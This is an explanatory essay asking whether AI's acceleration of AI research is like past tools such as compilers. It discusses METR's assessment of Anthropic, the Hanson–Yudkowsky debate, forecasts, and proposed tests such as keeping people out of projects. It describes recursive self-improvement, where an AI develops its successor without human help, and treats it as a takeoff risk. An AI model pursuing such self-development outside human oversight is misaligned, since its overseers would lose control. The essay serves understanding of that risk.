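If a tool instantly does a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, the pace can at most double when *f* is 0.5. The limit is 10 times when *f* is 0.9 and 100 times when *f* is 0.99. Compilers never brought *f* close to one, because somebody still had to decide what a program should do and write it.

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) similarly argues that in every major sector of the economy, removing all the people would always have cut output to zero, since machines such as tractors and combine harvesters do nothing without someone to operate them. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines alone can first produce anything at all in a sector.

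The compiler precedent therefore applies well to AI that writes code while researchers choose the experiments and judge the results, but it applies less well as people do less of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end of that process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

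### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias, about which past events to compare advanced AI with. At the time, no AI system could contribute much to research.

Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with the beginnings of farming and industry. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson expected many firms to share in the growth, as in the earlier transitions. He cited the inventor Douglas Engelbart, who hoped in the 1960s that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. The team produced the computer mouse and many other inventions, but it did not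 outpace the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution was a better guide than earlier automation. Natural selection had worked in much the same way for millions of years, yet a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to cities and rockets. He used compilers to show how self-improvement can stall. Running an optimising compiler on its own source code produces a faster compiler that generates the same programs as before, so repeating the process changes nothing. He expected an AI system not to stall in this way if each improvement also made it better at finding the next one.

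Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers in an older argument. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and then the researchers who design them start running on those chips. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Together, these and all later doublings take no more than four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. The calculation assumes that only thinking takes time, but factories and experiments don't speed up just because the researchers do.

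Hanson's comparison was the more conventional of the two, but it also predicted an enormous acceleration. People who say that history supports gradual change are often relying on only the last 200 years.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the most influential recent argument from past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who both worked on the method for assessing marginal risk. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant.

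Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products. Each moves at its own pace. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through safety-critical work such as medicine, however quickly the models improve.

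They also see the generality of today's models as the latest step in a long series. Engineers first had to rewire computers for each task, then could program them, then could train models on examples, and now anyone can give a model written instructions. Each step reduced the effort needed to make a computer do something new. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory work came to consist of running machines. They also expect companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

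In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that artificial general intelligence is not a milestone, because no level of capability leads to sudden effects. In July they asked whether AI could slow science by increasing the number of papers without increasing progress. In September they published a guide that explained their thesis and answered misreadings of it. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, predicted that the label "normal" would cause "constructive misinterpretation", because readers will wonder how anyone can apply it to generative AI.

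Writers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the models can still disagree with them about the consequences. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about AI expect very capable systems soon but think these systems will change the physical world slowly.

The argument from diffusion is strong for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and institutions change slowly. It is much weaker for AI companies, whose staff build the tools and can adopt them the same day, without waiting for a regulator or a supplier. If research at these companies speeds up, the models that everyone else is slowly adopting will change faster.

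### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

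METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

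METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, so *f* in the formula for partial automation was still below one.

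The public can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the rate of capability growth implies for researchers, without having seen the unredacted report. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose compute and methods each contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. If methods had contributed two units to compute's one, they would need to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much.

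Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up progress on methods by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12 times.

An earlier calculation gives a smaller number. In July, METR (2026) calculated the effect of an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the new code was as good as the old, standard economic assumptions gave a speed-up of √8, or 2.83. Putting 2.83 into Cotra's model makes overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. The two estimates do not contradict each other, since the July figure is older and counts only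 coding, but they show how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its wording. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for the company to define more precisely what such figures measure.

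### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. The baseline is a fixed period in the past, as it is in the company's threshold for novel weapons.

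In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

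On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company did not consider that model to have met it. Both can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

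Counting expected progress lets a company act before the evidence is complete. A threshold based only on observed progress would always be triggered too late, and here a gap of 0.03 determined whether the public was told "not yet". But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations.

### Forecasters and doubters

Forecasters have recently done badly by assuming that the near future would resemble the past. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies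 passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

Forecasts based on trends can become outdated within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model had reached about 12 hours by early March, up from five. The plausible range for that estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks left.

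Eighteen months of underestimates don't prove that the next forecasts will also be too low. AI researchers have been far too optimistic before. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier essays he argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as ideas, so a shortage of these other inputs soon limits what extra thinking can achieve.

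Cotra calculates that 100 times the labour would bring 10 times the progress in methods if labour can partly replace experiments, but almost no extra progress if it can't and the computers are already busy. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Erdil. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how strong that evidence is.

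Some doubts are about the measurements themselves. The essay *General capability* compares benchmark indexes with IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 don't really represent the same increase in intelligence. If the units are uncertain, so is the claim that progress has doubled. The problem is getting worse, as the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

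### How a smooth trend can hide a new cause

Defenders of the compiler precedent often point to smooth trends in progress. A trend shows how fast something is improving, but not why. Suppose a research group makes 10 equally useful advances every year. In the first year people make all 10, and five years later AI makes eight of them. A chart of the group's advances would still be a straight line, even though the group now relies mostly on AI, which could be copied a thousand times.

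A new cause can also stay hidden while it is small. Todd (2026) observed in an earlier essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies looks like steady exponential growth, although OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

For example, if two hypothetical companies start with revenues of 10 and 1 and grow 3.5 times and 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third. This growth rate approaches 10 as the faster company becomes most of the total, even though neither company's growth rate changes. If AI's contribution to research is growing faster than the human contribution, growth in the total will speed up in the same way, some time after the important change began.

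Attributing every acceleration in AI progress to AI's own work would also be a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps, and with a greater emphasis on learning by trial and error. A change in training method therefore likely caused this earlier acceleration, which was about as large as the one METR measured. METR's baseline begins just before the earlier acceleration, so Anthropic's present pace is about twice that already faster pace.

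To find out whether the cause has changed, researchers have to look at who does the work, or remove a contributor and see what happens.

| Measurement | If AI is a tool like a compiler | If AI has taken over the research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort past advances by who made them | People made nearly all the important ones | AI's share rises, even if the pace doesn't | People and AI often share the credit |
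| Take AI away from some researchers | They slow down | They slow down or stop | Researchers refuse to work without it |
| Take people away from some projects | The work stops | The work continues, perhaps more slowly | A company has to risk computing power on it |

In April 2026, METR classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can see each entry, which is rarely true of research inside a company.

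For a time, the standard experiment for measuring AI's effect on developers was to have them do some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, METR (2026) found that some developers would no longer do certain tasks without AI, specifically those where they expected it to help most. The experiment therefore probably understated AI's effect. A slowdown without AI also wouldn't show that AI differs from earlier tools such as compilers, since programmers would slow down enormously without those too.

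Taking people away is the more informative test. A compiler produces nothing without a programmer, so if the precedent holds, AI agents should produce nothing useful without people. Cotra uses the same test to define fully automated AI research: if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff, progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. A company could try this on a small scale without dismissing anyone. It could give agents a fixed amount of computing power and a research question, keep people out for a month, and compare the result with that of a normal team. If the agents produced nothing useful, the comparison with compilers would still hold for that kind of research.
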